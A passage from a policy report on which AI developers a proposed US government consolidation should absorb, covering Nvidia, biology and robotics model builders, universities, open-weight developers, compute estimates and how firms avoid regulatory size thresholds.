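Nvidia would be useful to a consolidation mainly because of its sales, which the government can control without owning the company. Export controls already limit what Nvidia may sell to China, and its forecast for the current quarter includes no data-centre computing revenue from there. A similar licence for large domestic orders, with a duty to report the buyers, would let officials see those orders and block new clusters. Even with a cap on Nvidia's own training runs and a count of the chips it keeps, this would cost far less than a takeover. It would not cover Google, which buys few of its training chips, so the government would need a separate arrangement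 for TPUs.

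## Builders of biology and robotics models

Nvidia also helped to train Evo 2, a model that reads and writes DNA, and it develops models that control robots. Specialised models like these are hard to cover with a general boundary, because the compute used to train a model is only loosely related to the harm it could do. MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* describes an experiment in which researchers reversed a drug-discovery model so that it looked for poisons, and produced designs for 40,000 toxic molecules within six hours. Tesla said in mid-2025 that its main training cluster was equivalent to about 67,000 H100s. At 40 per cent utilisation, that is enough for a run of 10^26 FLOP in about six weeks, and Tesla uses much of it to teach cars to drive. A test based on chips might well include Tesla but would certainly miss the drug-discovery model.

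### How a model learns from proteins and DNA

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters from an alphabet of twenty. They write DNA with four letters. A neural network can learn from these strings much as a chatbot learns from English.

The ESM family of protein models learns to predict hidden letters in a known protein's sequence from the rest of the sequence. Evolution tends to preserve proteins that work, so a model that predicts the missing letters well has picked up some of the rules that make a protein fold and function. Biohub (2026), the nonprofit that now develops the family, trained its latest language model, ESMC, on about 2.8 billion protein sequences. A second model, ESMFold2, uses what ESMC has learned to predict a protein's three-dimensional shape. Researchers can also use ESMFold2 to find a new protein that should stick to a chosen target.

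Evo 2 learns by predicting the next letter of DNA, much as most chatbots learn by predicting the next piece of text. *AI for Biologists* (2026) explains that this training makes such models well suited to generating new sequences. *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (Brixi, Durrant and colleagues) describes training the largest version on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA from all domains of life. To judge a mutation, a researcher compares the probability the model assigns to the DNA with and without it. A large drop suggests that the mutation is harmful. With some extra training on known cases, this approach did very well at sorting harmful from harmless variants of BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer.

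For harder design tasks, Brixi and colleagues paired Evo 2 with two other models. Evo 2 proposed several 128-letter stretches of DNA, the other models predicted how a cell would package each one, and the program kept the best and continued from there. The designs improved steadily as the researchers let Evo 2 propose more candidates. One of the other two models, Enformer, took about three days to train on 64 of Google's older TPUs, according to *Large Language Models in Bioinformatics* (2025). A user's ability to design DNA therefore depends partly on small supporting models and on computation after training, and a threshold based on Evo 2's training compute would count neither.

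### How much compute they take

Analysts usually estimate the training compute of a language model by multiplying the number of its weights, or parameters, by the letters or word-pieces it trains on, and then by six. Evo 2 has 40.3 billion parameters, so the estimate is

6 × 40.3 billion × 9.3 trillion ≈ 2.25 × 10^24 FLOP

Multiplying a model's parameters by its training letters and then by six gives an estimate of training compute, which *ProtModernBERT* (2026) calls a theoretical lower bound. The formula is easy to misapply. For ESM3, a protein model from the start-up EvolutionaryScale, Brixi and colleagues list 98 billion parameters and 771 billion letters, which yield 4.5 × 10^23 operations. The same table reports 1.07 × 10^24, more than twice as many, probably because ESM3 was trained on many of its letters more than once. An official who set a threshold of 5 × 10^23 would need to know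 which count to use, because ESM3 falls below the threshold on the first figure and above it on the second.

The table covers the largest biology models with a published or calculable figure. The last two columns again assume 40 per cent utilisation and $2 per H100 per hour. The figure for EDEN, a DNA model from the British company Basecamp Research, comes from applying the formula to its 28 billion parameters and 9.7 trillion letters.

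| Model | Developer | Training FLOP | H100s for a 100-day run | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESMC 6B | Biohub, US | 2.4 × 10^23 | 70 | $0.3 million |
| xTrimoPGLM-100B | BioMap and Tsinghua University, China | 6 × 10^23 | 170 | $0.8 million |
| ESM3 98B | EvolutionaryScale, US | 1.1 × 10^24 | 310 | $1.5 million |
| EDEN 28B | Basecamp Research, UK | 1.6 × 10^24 | 470 | $2.3 million |
| Evo 2 40B | Arc Institute, Nvidia and universities, US | 2.3 × 10^24 | 650 | $3.1 million |

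The ESMC figure comes from Biohub's *ESMC 6B hf*. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* puts the cost of a 10^24 run higher, in the high millions of dollars, but that is still a small sum for a large drug company. Evo 2 took about a sixteenth of the compute that Brixi and colleagues estimate for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, and by late 2026 the largest runs used considerably more than Llama had. Most biology models are far smaller. One DNA model in the survey of bioinformatics took about 80 minutes to train on a single chip.

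Compute also seems to matter less here than for chatbots. Epoch AI, which collected 1,196 biology models released since September 2024, thinks the amount and quality of data limit the field more than compute does, and that compute may matter even less for misuse. Profluent, a company that designs proteins, told Fortune (2025) that the scaling laws it had found were mostly about data. Serrano, Ciudad and Molina (2024), in *Are Protein Language Models Compute Optimal?*, trained a 35-million-parameter model that predicted proteins about as well as models with 15 billion and 100 billion parameters.

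That result doesn't settle the matter, because predicting hidden letters is only one measure of a protein model. Biohub's *A world model of protein biology* reports that ESMC got better at inferring long-range structure as it grew. Biohub has an interest in saying this about its own model, but it released the model, so others can check. The largest protein language models have grown by a factor of about 3.7 a year since 2021, according to Epoch AI.

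### The separate line for biology in 2023

President Biden's 2023 order set a separate reporting threshold for biology models, a thousandth of the general one. Anyone who trained a model with more than 10^23 operations "using primarily biological sequence data" had to report it. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* found one model above the threshold in early 2024, the Chinese xTrimoPGLM, which American reporting rules were unlikely to cover. More than a dozen others were within a factor of ten of the threshold. At 3.7-fold growth a year, training compute increases tenfold in less than two years.

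The word "primarily" left a gap in the rule. Galactica, a language model that Meta trained on scientific text, took more than 10^23 operations, and its training data included protein databases. Most of that data was ordinary text, however, so the rule probably didn't cover it. Epoch AI pointed out that a general model trained with 10^25 FLOP sees around ten trillion word-pieces. If each of the roughly seven billion known protein sequences has 300 letters, together they come to about two trillion, so all of them could be included as a minority of the data. A developer could therefore train a model on every known protein without having to report it to the government under either threshold.

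No federal compute threshold for biology models replaced the order's after it was revoked. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, focused on a later step, the purchase of synthetic DNA. It proposed that institutions with federal research funding use only suppliers that screen orders and customers. The compute thresholds now in force elsewhere don't cover these models. California's is more than forty times Evo 2's training compute. The EU's 10^23 threshold applies only to models that generate language, images or video, which protein models don't.

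In practice, the developers decide for themselves whether to add safeguards. Epoch AI found documented safeguards for 95 per cent of frontier language models and 1.4 per cent of the other biology models.

### Whether these models add to weapons risk

The best laboratory evidence concerns bacteriophages, the viruses that infect bacteria. Researchers used genome models, including Evo 2, to write complete genomes for phages that attack *E. coli*, then built and tested the designs. Sixteen worked, about 5.6 per cent according to ScienceBlog, which implies that the team tested about 285. The experiment shows that a model can write the whole genome of a working virus, but not that anyone could do the same for a virus that infects people. That is a much harder biological problem, and Evo 2's developers tried to prevent the model from being used for it.

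Brixi and colleagues left viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms out of Evo 2's training data, then tested whether this had limited the model's abilities with such viruses. Evo 2 was poor at predicting their genomes, and its predictions about mutations in human viral proteins did not correlate with laboratory measurements. Its output was effectively random when the team tried to make it produce those proteins.

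Brixi and colleagues warn that further training on a particular task might bypass the protection, and Epoch AI makes the same point about any model whose weights are public, as Evo 2's are. Biohub's safeguards have a similar weakness. Its website restricts work on sequences from controlled pathogens and toxins, but anyone can download the weights of ESMC and ESMFold2 and run them on their own computers without those restrictions. Biohub first assessed the risks, including what comparable open models could already do, and concluded that release was justified.

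Homeland Security Newswire's *AI‑Designed Viruses Are a Test of Whether Biosecurity Can Keep Pace*, by engineers who work on vaccine manufacturing and public health security, supports continuing the research. They stress that a DNA sequence on a computer is several steps away from a threat, because someone still has to make the DNA, assemble it correctly and test it, and could be stopped at each step. MIT Technology Review reports that many scientists think existing measures are enough. Pappas is more worried, and argues in *Scientists are using AI to design new viruses. What could go wrong?* that research is outpacing regulation.

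The two camps mostly disagree about which step is hardest. If it is the laboratory work, a design tool adds little, because a group skilled enough to build and test a new virus could probably copy a known one. If such groups already exist but lack a pathogen that gets past existing vaccines, a design tool could matter a great deal. The poison experiment is consistent with either view, since the researchers only listed molecules and never made them.

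Epoch AI found reported evaluations of dangerous abilities for 2.3 per cent of the 1,196 models, or about 27. Frontier language models made up 68 per cent of those, leaving about nine others. The absence of reported danger from specialised models is therefore weak evidence that they are safe.

General-purpose models have been scrutinised more than specialised biology models and appear more dangerous. Anthropic said that Mythos 5, the model underlying a chatbot, could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. Such a model can also operate specialised tools, many of which are free to download, and explain the results to somebody who doesn't understand them. A consolidation that took over the general-purpose developers might therefore address much of the biological risk without taking over any protein laboratories.

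### Robots built on other developers' models

A general robot-control model takes in camera images and an instruction such as "fold the shirt" and outputs motor commands many times a second. Developers usually start with a model that already connects images and language, then train it further on recordings of people controlling robots to perform tasks.

Physical Intelligence, a San Francisco start-up, built its first model, π0, in 2024 on PaliGemma, an open-weight Google model with three billion parameters. It added a part about a tenth that size to produce the robot's movements. Figure, which makes humanoid robots, described a similar design in 2025, in which an open-weight model with seven billion parameters interprets the scene and a network of 80 million controls the body. Figure trained the system on about 500 hours of demonstrations. Google's Gemini Robotics is a version of Gemini.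 Skild AI, which wants one model to control many kinds of robot, gives little detail about size or compute, and Tesla says little about the model behind its Optimus robot.

Nvidia published the most useful figure. Pre-training the first version of its GR00T model, with about two billion parameters, took roughly 50,000 hours of H100 time. At 40 per cent utilisation that comes to

50,000 × 3,600 seconds × 4 × 10^14 ≈ 7 × 10^22 FLOP

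This is less compute than ESMC took, and renting it would cost about $100,000. The figure excludes the compute other developers used to train the underlying vision and language models. Physical Intelligence, Google and Nvidia have since released newer versions, and their training runs have probably grown, but the shortage of robot data limits how much compute a developer can use productively.

Few of the purposes of a consolidation would require including these companies. OpenAI doesn't hurry its next model because of advances in robotics, so absorbing robot builders would do little to end a race between AI developers. Thieves who stole a robot model's weights would gain little beyond a commercial advantage. The armed forces could normally get drone software by contract. Sharing profits is the only purpose that clearly covers robotics, and Senator Sanders's bill includes robotics for that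 reason.

Robots would matter enormously if a very capable AI controlled large numbers of them, but that is a reason to worry about the AI. Robot builders depend on general-purpose models for most of what their machines understand, so a government that held those models could influence robotics by deciding what to publish. That influence would take effect slowly. Physical Intelligence, for example, could keep using its copy of PaliGemma or switch to an open-weight Chinese model, which the US government might consider worse.

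### Three rules for specialised builders

A boundary could deal with specialised builders in at least three ways. An exemption would count only a company's general-purpose models. Domain lines would add a separate threshold for each field, for example 10^23 FLOP for biology and the same for robots. A trigger would leave specialised builders alone until they trained a general-purpose model, then absorb them even if that model was well behind the frontier.

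The table applies these to seven developers. It assumes that the general boundary is six months behind the leader on the September capabilities index, which included Google and excluded Nvidia. It also assumes a floor of 10^23 FLOP for the trigger, so that student projects don't count.

| Developer | Specialised work | Exemption | Domain lines at 10^23 | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | AlphaFold, Gemini Robotics | In, for Gemini | In | In, for Gemini |
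| Nvidia | GR00T, share of Evo 2 | Out | In, for Evo 2 | In, for Nemotron |
| Biohub | ESMC, ESMFold2 | Out | In | Out |
| Arc Institute | Evo 2 | Out | In | Out |
| Physical Intelligence | π0 and successors | Out | Unclear | Out |
| Figure | Humanoid robots | Out | Unclear | Out |
| Tesla | Self-driving cars, Optimus | Out | Probably in | Out |

Exempting specialised models would disrupt the least work, but officials would have to define "specialised". The 2023 order shows that the share of biological data in a model's training is a poor criterion. The kinds of input and output a model can handle are a better one. A model that handles only amino acid sequences can't write a computer program, however much compute was used to train it. Robot models are harder to classify because they keep some of the language ability of the model they are built on. A company could train a very large general-purpose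 model, attach a robot arm and claim the exemption. To prevent this, officials should give any model that handles ordinary language the same general tests as a chatbot, and exempt it only if it scores badly.

The exemption would mainly harm a project meant to keep dangerous weights from thieves, because it would leave out a company that had trained a model on human viruses and kept it private, which is the sort of developer such a project should include. It would do almost no harm to a project meant to end a race.

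A consolidation defined by domain would include Biohub and the Arc Institute, and would put substantial medical work at risk. Biohub used ESMFold2 to design proteins against five targets in cancer and immunology. In the laboratory, between 36 and 88 per cent of the small designs bound to their targets, as did 15 to 29 per cent of the antibody-like ones. For one target, a protein that some tumours use to hide from the immune system, the designs restored the activity of immune cells in laboratory tests. Biohub says the computer search took days instead of months or years. The work is at an early stage, and none of the designs is a drug yet. A takeover wouldn't erase the published models, but it would interrupt work on the next ones, and scientists who came to Biohub for open research might not stay in a secret government project.

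The government would gain little from absorbing these developers. Biohub has released ESMC under a licence that lets anyone use it, so absorbing Biohub would not give the government control over who uses the model. In the earlier invented example, a protein-model company cost $10 billion to absorb and could cause $2,000 billion of harm. Absorbing it would be worthwhile only if that reduced the chance of the harm by more than half a percentage point, and taking over its existing models would not contribute to that reduction.

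Domain lines in biology also do badly on Heim and Koessler's two tests for such a line, which are whether more compute reliably means more risk in the field and how many developers would cross the line. Heim and Koessler were unsure whether more compute reliably means more risk in biology. Many laboratories could cross a line at 10^23, because a run of that size needs about 29 H100s for 100 days, which cost roughly $140,000 to rent. The line would still miss the poison-finder and ESM-2, Meta's older protein model, which took around 10^22 and which 58 models in Epoch AI's collection build on.

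Another problem with absorbing whoever crosses the line is that the researchers may already have left. The ESM researchers left Meta to found EvolutionaryScale, and Rosetta Commons' *Biohub releases open source models that utilize evolution* (2026) reports that Biohub has since recruited the team. Taking over EvolutionaryScale for training ESM3 would therefore no longer bring in the people who made it. Several organizations developed Evo 2. Arc Institute's *Evo 2* (2026) credits scientists from Arc and Nvidia, three Californian universities, the University of Washington and the company Goodfire. Greg Brockman, who signed September's accord for OpenAI, was a core contributor.

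A rule that selected biology models by their training data would fit the danger better. Of the 1,009 models whose training data Epoch AI could identify, 38 were trained on GISAID, a database of influenza and coronavirus sequences. A rule covering models trained on viruses that infect people would include models like these and leave out Evo 2, rewarding its developers for keeping such viruses out of its training data. But people also use models trained on these viruses to predict which flu strain will spread and to design vaccines, so taking over their builders would be a bad mistake. The rule would be much better used to decide which models need a licence that requires secure storage of the weights and a test before release.

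For robots, a 10^23 threshold would mostly separate companies by how much data they had collected. It would probably cover Tesla. Cars already on the road depend on Tesla's self-driving software for safety, so a gap in updates could be dangerous. Figure says that in 2025 its robots loaded more than 90,000 metal parts at a BMW factory in South Carolina. Interrupting that work would inconvenience BMW without making anyone safer.

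**The trigger** gives almost the same result as the exemption on the day it takes effect, except that it also covers Nvidia because of Nemotron. It would later cover any robot or drug company that decided to compete with the chatbot makers. This is sensible for a project meant to have no private rivals, since such a company might already have the chips and some of the staff. It would be harsh on a company that only wanted a decent language model for its own robots, but raising the floor from 10^23 to 10^25 would let such a company build one.

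Absorbing Google or Nvidia under any of these rules would also take in their specialised work. Google's AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins, and drug researchers around the world use its public database, which held about 214 million predicted structures in early 2024. A government project could keep AlphaFold and Nvidia's GR00T robotics models running, or spin them off, but someone would have to decide to do so before the engineers were reassigned.

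Tesla could finish a 10^26-operation training run in about six weeks, so a rule that applied only to finished models would take effect too late. The trigger should apply when a company starts a general-purpose run above the compute threshold, and the company should have to ask permission first. Tesla could then choose between staying a car company and joining the project. Officials would also have to decide whether Tesla and xAI count as one company, since Musk runs both.

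## Universities, nonprofits and open-weight developers

Universities have far less computing power than Tesla. Marlowe, Stanford's shared cluster, has 248 H100s for more than 190 research groups, according to Stanford's *Research Focus*. Even if every group gave up its time on the cluster, a training run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 32 years at 40 per cent utilisation. University and nonprofit teams that want to train a large language model therefore usually need chips from a company or a government.

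### Small developers on borrowed chips

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) is a Seattle nonprofit that publishes the weights, training data and code of its OLMo models so that others can repeat the training. The largest of its Olmo 3 models has 32 billion parameters. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports about 56 days from the start of training to the finished model, on 1,024 H100 chips. That is 1.4 million chip-hours, which *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) prices at about $2.75 million. OpenAI used 2.1 million chip-hours on its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b.

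Marin, a project that began at Stanford, trained a model of the same size on Google's TPUs. According to Marin's retrospective, training started on four blocks of chips that Google could reclaim at any time, dropped to three when spare capacity ran short, and finished on a reserved block of an older type. A government that took control of Google's chips would decide whether projects like this one could continue, even if the consolidation excluded every university.

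The table compares these models with some others. Marin's figure comes from the formula used for Evo 2. Olmo's is calculated from its chip-hours, assuming 40 per cent utilisation, and is probably too high because the chips were not training the whole time. The Apertus figure is its developers' estimate. The rest are from Epoch AI, which calls its Grok 4 estimate speculative.

| Model | Developer | Training FLOP | H100s for a 100-day run |
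|---|---|---|---|
| Marin 32B | Stanford-led project, US | 1.2 × 10^24 | 360 |
| Olmo 3 32B | Ai2, US | 2.0 × 10^24 | 570 |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI, US | 4.9 × 10^24 | 1,400 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot, China | 5.8 × 10^24 | 1,700 |
| Apertus 70B | Swiss universities | 6.7 × 10^24 | 2,000 |
| Grok 4 | xAI, US | 5 × 10^26 | 145,000 |

The American academic models are behind in ability too. Marin 32B averaged 65.2 on 19 standard tests, about the same as Google's Gemma 3 27B. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 32B, released about a year before Marin, averaged 68.1. LLMBase's *ai2 Models* gives Olmo 3.1, an improved version from December 2025, 59 per cent on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The best commercial models that month scored about 90 per cent.

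Apertus suggests that a consolidation should not leave out academic developers on the assumption that they lack compute. Its developers trained it on a public Swiss supercomputer, and *Apertus* (2025) estimates that someone could repeat the run in about 90 days on 4,096 chips. They used slightly more compute than Moonshot needed for Kimi K2.5, which scores 148 on Epoch AI's capabilities index, just below GPT-5's 150. Apertus is much weaker than either model. So at least one public computer was already big enough to train a model close to GPT-5, but its users lacked Moonshot's data and methods.

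### How current laws treat research

New York's RAISE Act does not apply to accredited colleges and universities in the state "to the extent" that they are doing academic research on AI models, according to the New York State Senate's *Section 1426 Exceptions* (2026). It also exempts Empire AI, a consortium of the state's universities with a publicly funded computing centre, without that condition. The academic exemption changes little for now, because no university is close to training a model above the law's threshold.

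A takeover law could not simply copy this wording, which would exempt Columbia but not Stanford. It would also leave out Ai2, Biohub and the Arc Institute, because none of them is a college. The phrase "to the extent" is worth keeping, though, because a university that sold access to a large model would lose the exemption only for that business.

The EU's AI Act exempts some research, whatever type of institution does it. It does not apply to models developed and used solely for scientific research, or to research on a model before it goes on the market. The exemption probably ends once a university publishes the weights, although the Act requires less paperwork for open models that pose no systemic risk. California's law has no separate exemption for universities and relies on its thresholds to determine which developers it covers. Under President Biden's order, companies had to report large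 training runs, but any organisation had to report a large computing cluster.

The European wording would be dangerous in a takeover law because Safe Superintelligence, which has sold nothing, could describe everything it does as research, and so could any lab that kept its best model in-house. New York's wording avoids this problem because a start-up cannot easily become an accredited college. A usable exemption would probably need to name the kinds of institution it covers, including nonprofits, and cap the size of their training runs.

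### Reasons to leave them out, and to take some in

OpenAI is not speeding up its work to compete with Olmo 3, so absorbing Ai2, the nonprofit that develops it, would not slow a race. Ai2 also publishes its weights, so there are none to keep secret. Taking over a university would be even harder to justify than taking over Microsoft, because it would bring in thousands of people who have nothing to do with AI.

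The work of these groups would also be useful to a government running a consolidation. According to Ai2, outside researchers have used its open models to find unintended behaviours, gaps in medical knowledge and the origins of some reasoning abilities. They could not have done this with a model they could only prompt. In November Ai2 released Olmicro, five small models of 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters, with copies saved throughout training so that others can study when each ability appears. Before a training run of 10^23 FLOP had finished, Marin published a forecast of how well it would turn out. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) describes the aim as knowing before training starts that a model will be good. Officials who wanted to set a boundary by forecasting what developers could train would need this kind of public evidence.

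Universities also train the people a government project would need to hire, and they employ many of the independent experts who could tell whether the project was behaving badly. The number of these experts at universities is already shrinking. *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* (Hashim, 2026) lists economists and philosophers who had just left universities for Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and reports that an entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times a typical professor's salary.

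The arguments for including some of these groups are that new methods begin there, that staff move, and that public computing is growing.

Some training methods originate at universities and nonprofits. Direct preference optimisation, now a common way to train a model on human judgements, came from Stanford in 2023. Ai2's *Open by design* (2026) reports that a newer design, Olmo Hybrid, matched earlier models with roughly half the training data in some cases. If that held at large scale, it could help a developer as much as doubling its chips. But the government project could use published methods like everyone else. Absorbing the inventors would only keep their next method from others, including Chinese developers, who have good methods of their own.

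The movement of staff matters more, but so far it has been towards the companies. At least ten people left Ai2 for Microsoft's Superintelligence team in 2026, including the core of the OLMo group, according to GeekWire's *Microsoft adds more former Ai2 researchers to its superintelligence team*. Ai2 had only about 200 staff. Its board chair, Bill Hilf, said it was "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit", and the researchers moved to a company with more chips. After a consolidation, some researchers would move to universities, the obvious refuge for anyone who refused to join a government project. One person can also work for both a university and a company. When Ali Farhadi resigned as Ai2's chief executive, GeekWire expected him to stay on as a professor at the University of Washington, and he has since joined the Microsoft team.

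The growth of public computing is the strongest of the three arguments, because researchers who moved to a university to avoid the consolidation could do little without computing power. The National Science Foundation and Nvidia have committed $152 million over five years to open models for science at Ai2, and the first chips came online in May 2026. If Ai2 spent all the money on H100s at the $2 an hour used earlier, it would get about 10^26 FLOP. Ai2 estimates that exploratory work is 82 per cent of a training effort in some cases. At that share, about 2 × 10^25 FLOP would be left for finished models. Salaries will reduce that, but Ai2 could plausibly cross the EU's threshold before the money runs out.

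The Department of Energy's national laboratories will have far more computing power. In October 2025 the department announced Solstice, a planned machine at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago with 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. At the speed assumed earlier for Microsoft's chips, it could finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in under 12 days. The government already owns Argonne, so it would not need to take it over, but it would need to decide whether the laboratory's own training runs came under the consolidated project and whether a professor who won time on the machine could train a frontier model with it.

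A ceiling on training compute would handle most of these cases. A university or nonprofit could stay outside the consolidation but would need permission for any training run above 10^25 FLOP. Marin, Ai2 and all the American biology developers discussed earlier would stay outside today. If Ai2 reached the ceiling in 2028, the decision would be whether to allow that training run, and Ai2 would stay independent either way.

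### Publishing from inside a government project

Absorption would change the legal status of research as well as its management. American policy on restricting research results dates from National Security Decision Directive 189, which President Reagan signed in 1985. It defines fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly. Under the directive, these results should stay unrestricted as far as possible, and if national security requires control, the government should classify the work.

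The Commerce Department's export controls generally don't cover technology that arises from fundamental research and that the researchers intend to publish. A university loses this protection if it accepts a sponsor's veto over publication, though it can allow the sponsor a short review to protect a patent. The protection also matters on campus, because explaining controlled technology to a foreign student in California can count as exporting it to the student's country. More than half of American doctorates in computer science go to people on temporary visas.

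Under the 2009 executive order on classification, officials can classify information only if the government owns, produces or controls it, and they cannot classify basic scientific research that is not clearly related to national security. Officials therefore cannot ordinarily classify Marin's training methods while Marin is a Stanford project. If the government took over the project, the methods would become government information, and an official could classify them by arguing that they related to national security.

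If a consolidation absorbed a university research group, the group's doctoral students might write theses that no outsider could read. Foreign students would probably have to leave, since clearances generally go only to citizens. Universities that do classified work have usually kept it separate for these reasons. MIT runs Lincoln Laboratory away from its main campus, and Stanford cut its ties with the Stanford Research Institute in 1970 after students protested about its military work. A government that wanted a few academics in its project could likewise hire them into a separate laboratory and leave their departments alone.

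The government could impose secrecy without taking over any developers. The 1946 Atomic Energy Act restricted information about making atomic weapons and fissionable material, regardless of who produced the information. A similar AI law might forbid anyone to publish methods for training models above some level of capability. It would protect secrets more thoroughly than a takeover of selected laboratories, but it would face a serious First Amendment challenge. It would also end much of the open research that makes universities worth leaving out of a consolidation.

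### Gathering laboratories by agreement

The Department of Energy already brings many of these organisations together without owning them. President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025 to apply AI to science and double the productivity of American research within a decade. The department's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (2025) lists the first partners, who signed memorandums of understanding that December. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business, Nvidia and xAI, as well as Accenture, Dell and IBM. The list does not include Meta or any university.

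The partners had either answered a public request for information or already had projects with the department. Amazon, for example, was building tools with Idaho National Laboratory. Radical AI, a New York company with no active project, "went back and forth" with officials to adapt the wording of its memorandum, according to FedScoop. Such memoranda normally record an intention to work together and transfer no ownership.

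In February 2026 the Department of Energy set up the Genesis Mission Consortium, which a contractor administers, and published 26 scientific and technical challenges for it (University of Washington, *Energy Department Launches Genesis Mission Consortium*, 2026). By July its members were all 17 national laboratories, five sites of the agency that maintains nuclear weapons, and 41 companies, nonprofits and philanthropies. The Department of Energy (2026) said that members had committed more than $800 million in computing time, access to models, expertise and money, and that the department was now approaching universities.

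The membership list would be a poor way to decide which developers to take over, because it leaves out Meta, which signed the White House accord, and includes consultants and server makers. The sums are also small for companies of this size. Microsoft's planned capital spending comes to more than $800 million every two days.

The agreements are more useful as an alternative to a takeover for the developers discussed here. A government that wanted an academic group's help could offer it chips and a contract, and the group could still publish anything it had not agreed to keep secret. But such an agreement does not restrict which models a partner trains, so it cannot replace a takeover of OpenAI or Google.

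### Weights that are already out

Mint's August 2026 survey of American open-weight developers includes Nvidia and four start-ups: Arcee AI, Reflection AI, Poolside and Thinking Machines. Mint's *The race to build an American alternative to cheap AI from China* reports that Arcee bet much of its remaining cash on a 33-day pre-training run. A government could easily buy Arcee and get its staff and unreleased work, but everyone who had downloaded the earlier model would still have it.

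They could also keep improving it, often very cheaply. *Buy versus Build an LLM* reports that one adaptation of Google's nine-billion-parameter Gemma model to South-East Asian languages took 1,350 H100 hours of further training, or about $2,700 at $2 an hour. On 1 December 2026 Ai2 released DR Tulu 2, a research assistant it made by further training Alibaba's open Qwen3.5-4B. Gigazine's *わずか40億パラメーターで100倍規模の大型AIモデルに匹敵する調査能力を備えた「DR Tulu 2」が登場* (2026) reports that it matches the research ability of models about a hundred times its size.

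As the Ai2 example suggests, the best starting points are often Chinese. Blaze Media's *Open-source AI is pitched as freedom* (2026) listed GLM-5.2, MiniMax-M3, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6 as the four strongest downloadable models in July, by Artificial Analysis's index. Chinese companies made all four. Even if an American consolidation absorbed every open-weight developer in the country, these companies could still publish new models and Americans could still download them.

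How much that matters depends on how far behind the open models are. Epoch AI estimates that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months between January and late May 2026. For each day, it found the most recent date when the overall leader was not significantly better than that day's leading open model. This test is generous because an open model can pass with a slightly lower score. When Epoch AI required the open model's score to be higher, the gap grew to six months. The average difference in scores was 8 points, or about seven months of progress at the usual 14 points a year.

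*How far behind are open models* reports private tests suggesting that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. But the open models have improved since May. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judged in August that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding tasks that had made Anthropic so much money.

A boundary six months behind the leader would include the best open developers if they were four months behind and exclude them if they were seven months behind, but the American government could not take them over in either case. The gap matters more because it limits what a consolidation can achieve. If it is four months, anyone outside the project, in any country, can download a model about as good as the project's best from four months earlier.

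The gap between the best closed and open-weight models might widen after a consolidation. Some open developers may be keeping up partly by training on the outputs of American models, and they would lose that help if the project stopped selling access. The gap would shrink if the project slowed down. A project that paused to fix a safety problem, as Forethought hopes a monopoly could, would have between four and eight months before an open-weight model matched its best model.

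## How developers could stay outside, and rules that answer it

Chinese developers would stay outside an American consolidation because American law doesn't reach them. American developers could stay outside by changing their models, their accounts or their ownership until they no longer met the test for inclusion. Many of these changes would be legal. Economists have measured how firms behave near other legal limits, which gives some idea of how many developers would try to stay outside.

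### What firms do near a size limit

In France, a company with 50 or more employees has to set up a works council, form a health and safety committee and share profits with its staff, among other duties. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, studied tax records and found far fewer manufacturers with 50 employees than with 49. Firm sizes normally follow a smooth curve. They compared the records with that curve and estimated that firms which would otherwise have had up to about 58 employees were staying at 49. They put the cost of the rules at the equivalent of a 2.3 per cent tax on labour, and the loss to the French economy at 3.4 per cent of GDP, or 1.3 per cent if wages could fall freely. Staff at firms just below the limit also worked longer, about 1,710 hours a year instead of the expected 1,650.

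Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022), in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, found that many French firms declaring 49 employees had more. Employers declare their own staff numbers on tax returns and aren't fined for errors. Payroll records list every employee, and errors there can bring heavy fines. When Askenazy and colleagues recalculated firm sizes from payroll records, using the same definition as the tax returns, the spike in firms at 49 employees disappeared. The share of firms understating their size jumped from about 50 to about 70 per cent at the limit. Leaving out exactly one employee became much more common among firms with 50 employees, and leaving out exactly two became more common among firms with 51. Understating seems to have helped firms avoid the rules, because the share with a works council rose from about 25 to 60 per cent only when the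 declared figure passed 49.

Garicano and colleagues doubted that misreporting mattered much, since France has over 2,000 inspectors and a worker is harder to hide than income. The payroll evidence is hard to reconcile with that, at least for the spike itself. Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu (2022), in *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds*, add that the limit may have had little effect on firms' growth. Whoever is right about growth, a boundary should rely on records that a developer would find hard or expensive to falsify.

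Some American banks limited their actual size after the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 imposed stricter rules on banks with assets above $10 billion and further rules above $50 billion. In *Watch what they do, not what they say*, Alvero, Ando and Xiao (2021) found that banks clustered just below both limits after the Act but not before it, and that they did not cluster below $20 billion or $40 billion. Banks that would have grown to about $11 billion stayed under the first limit, and those that would have reached about $52 billion stayed under the second. In *Differential bank behaviors around the Dodd–Frank Act size thresholds*, Bouwman, Hu and Johnson (2018) found that banks just under the limits also increased their assets and loans more slowly. The clustering weakened after Congress relaxed the rules in 2018.

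These effects are small, but so was the cost of the rules. Alvero and colleagues estimate it at 0.41 per cent of annual profits at the first limit and another 0.11 per cent at the second, well below what banks themselves had claimed. Their method relies on finding the bank for which shrinking and paying are equally attractive. If *d* is the natural logarithm of the size that bank would prefer divided by the limit, then

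share of profits lost to the rules = 1 − (1 + *d*) × e^(−*d*)

The formula also works in reverse, giving the largest bank that would shrink to avoid a given loss. In the table, only the first loss is an estimate from real banks. **The other three are invented.**

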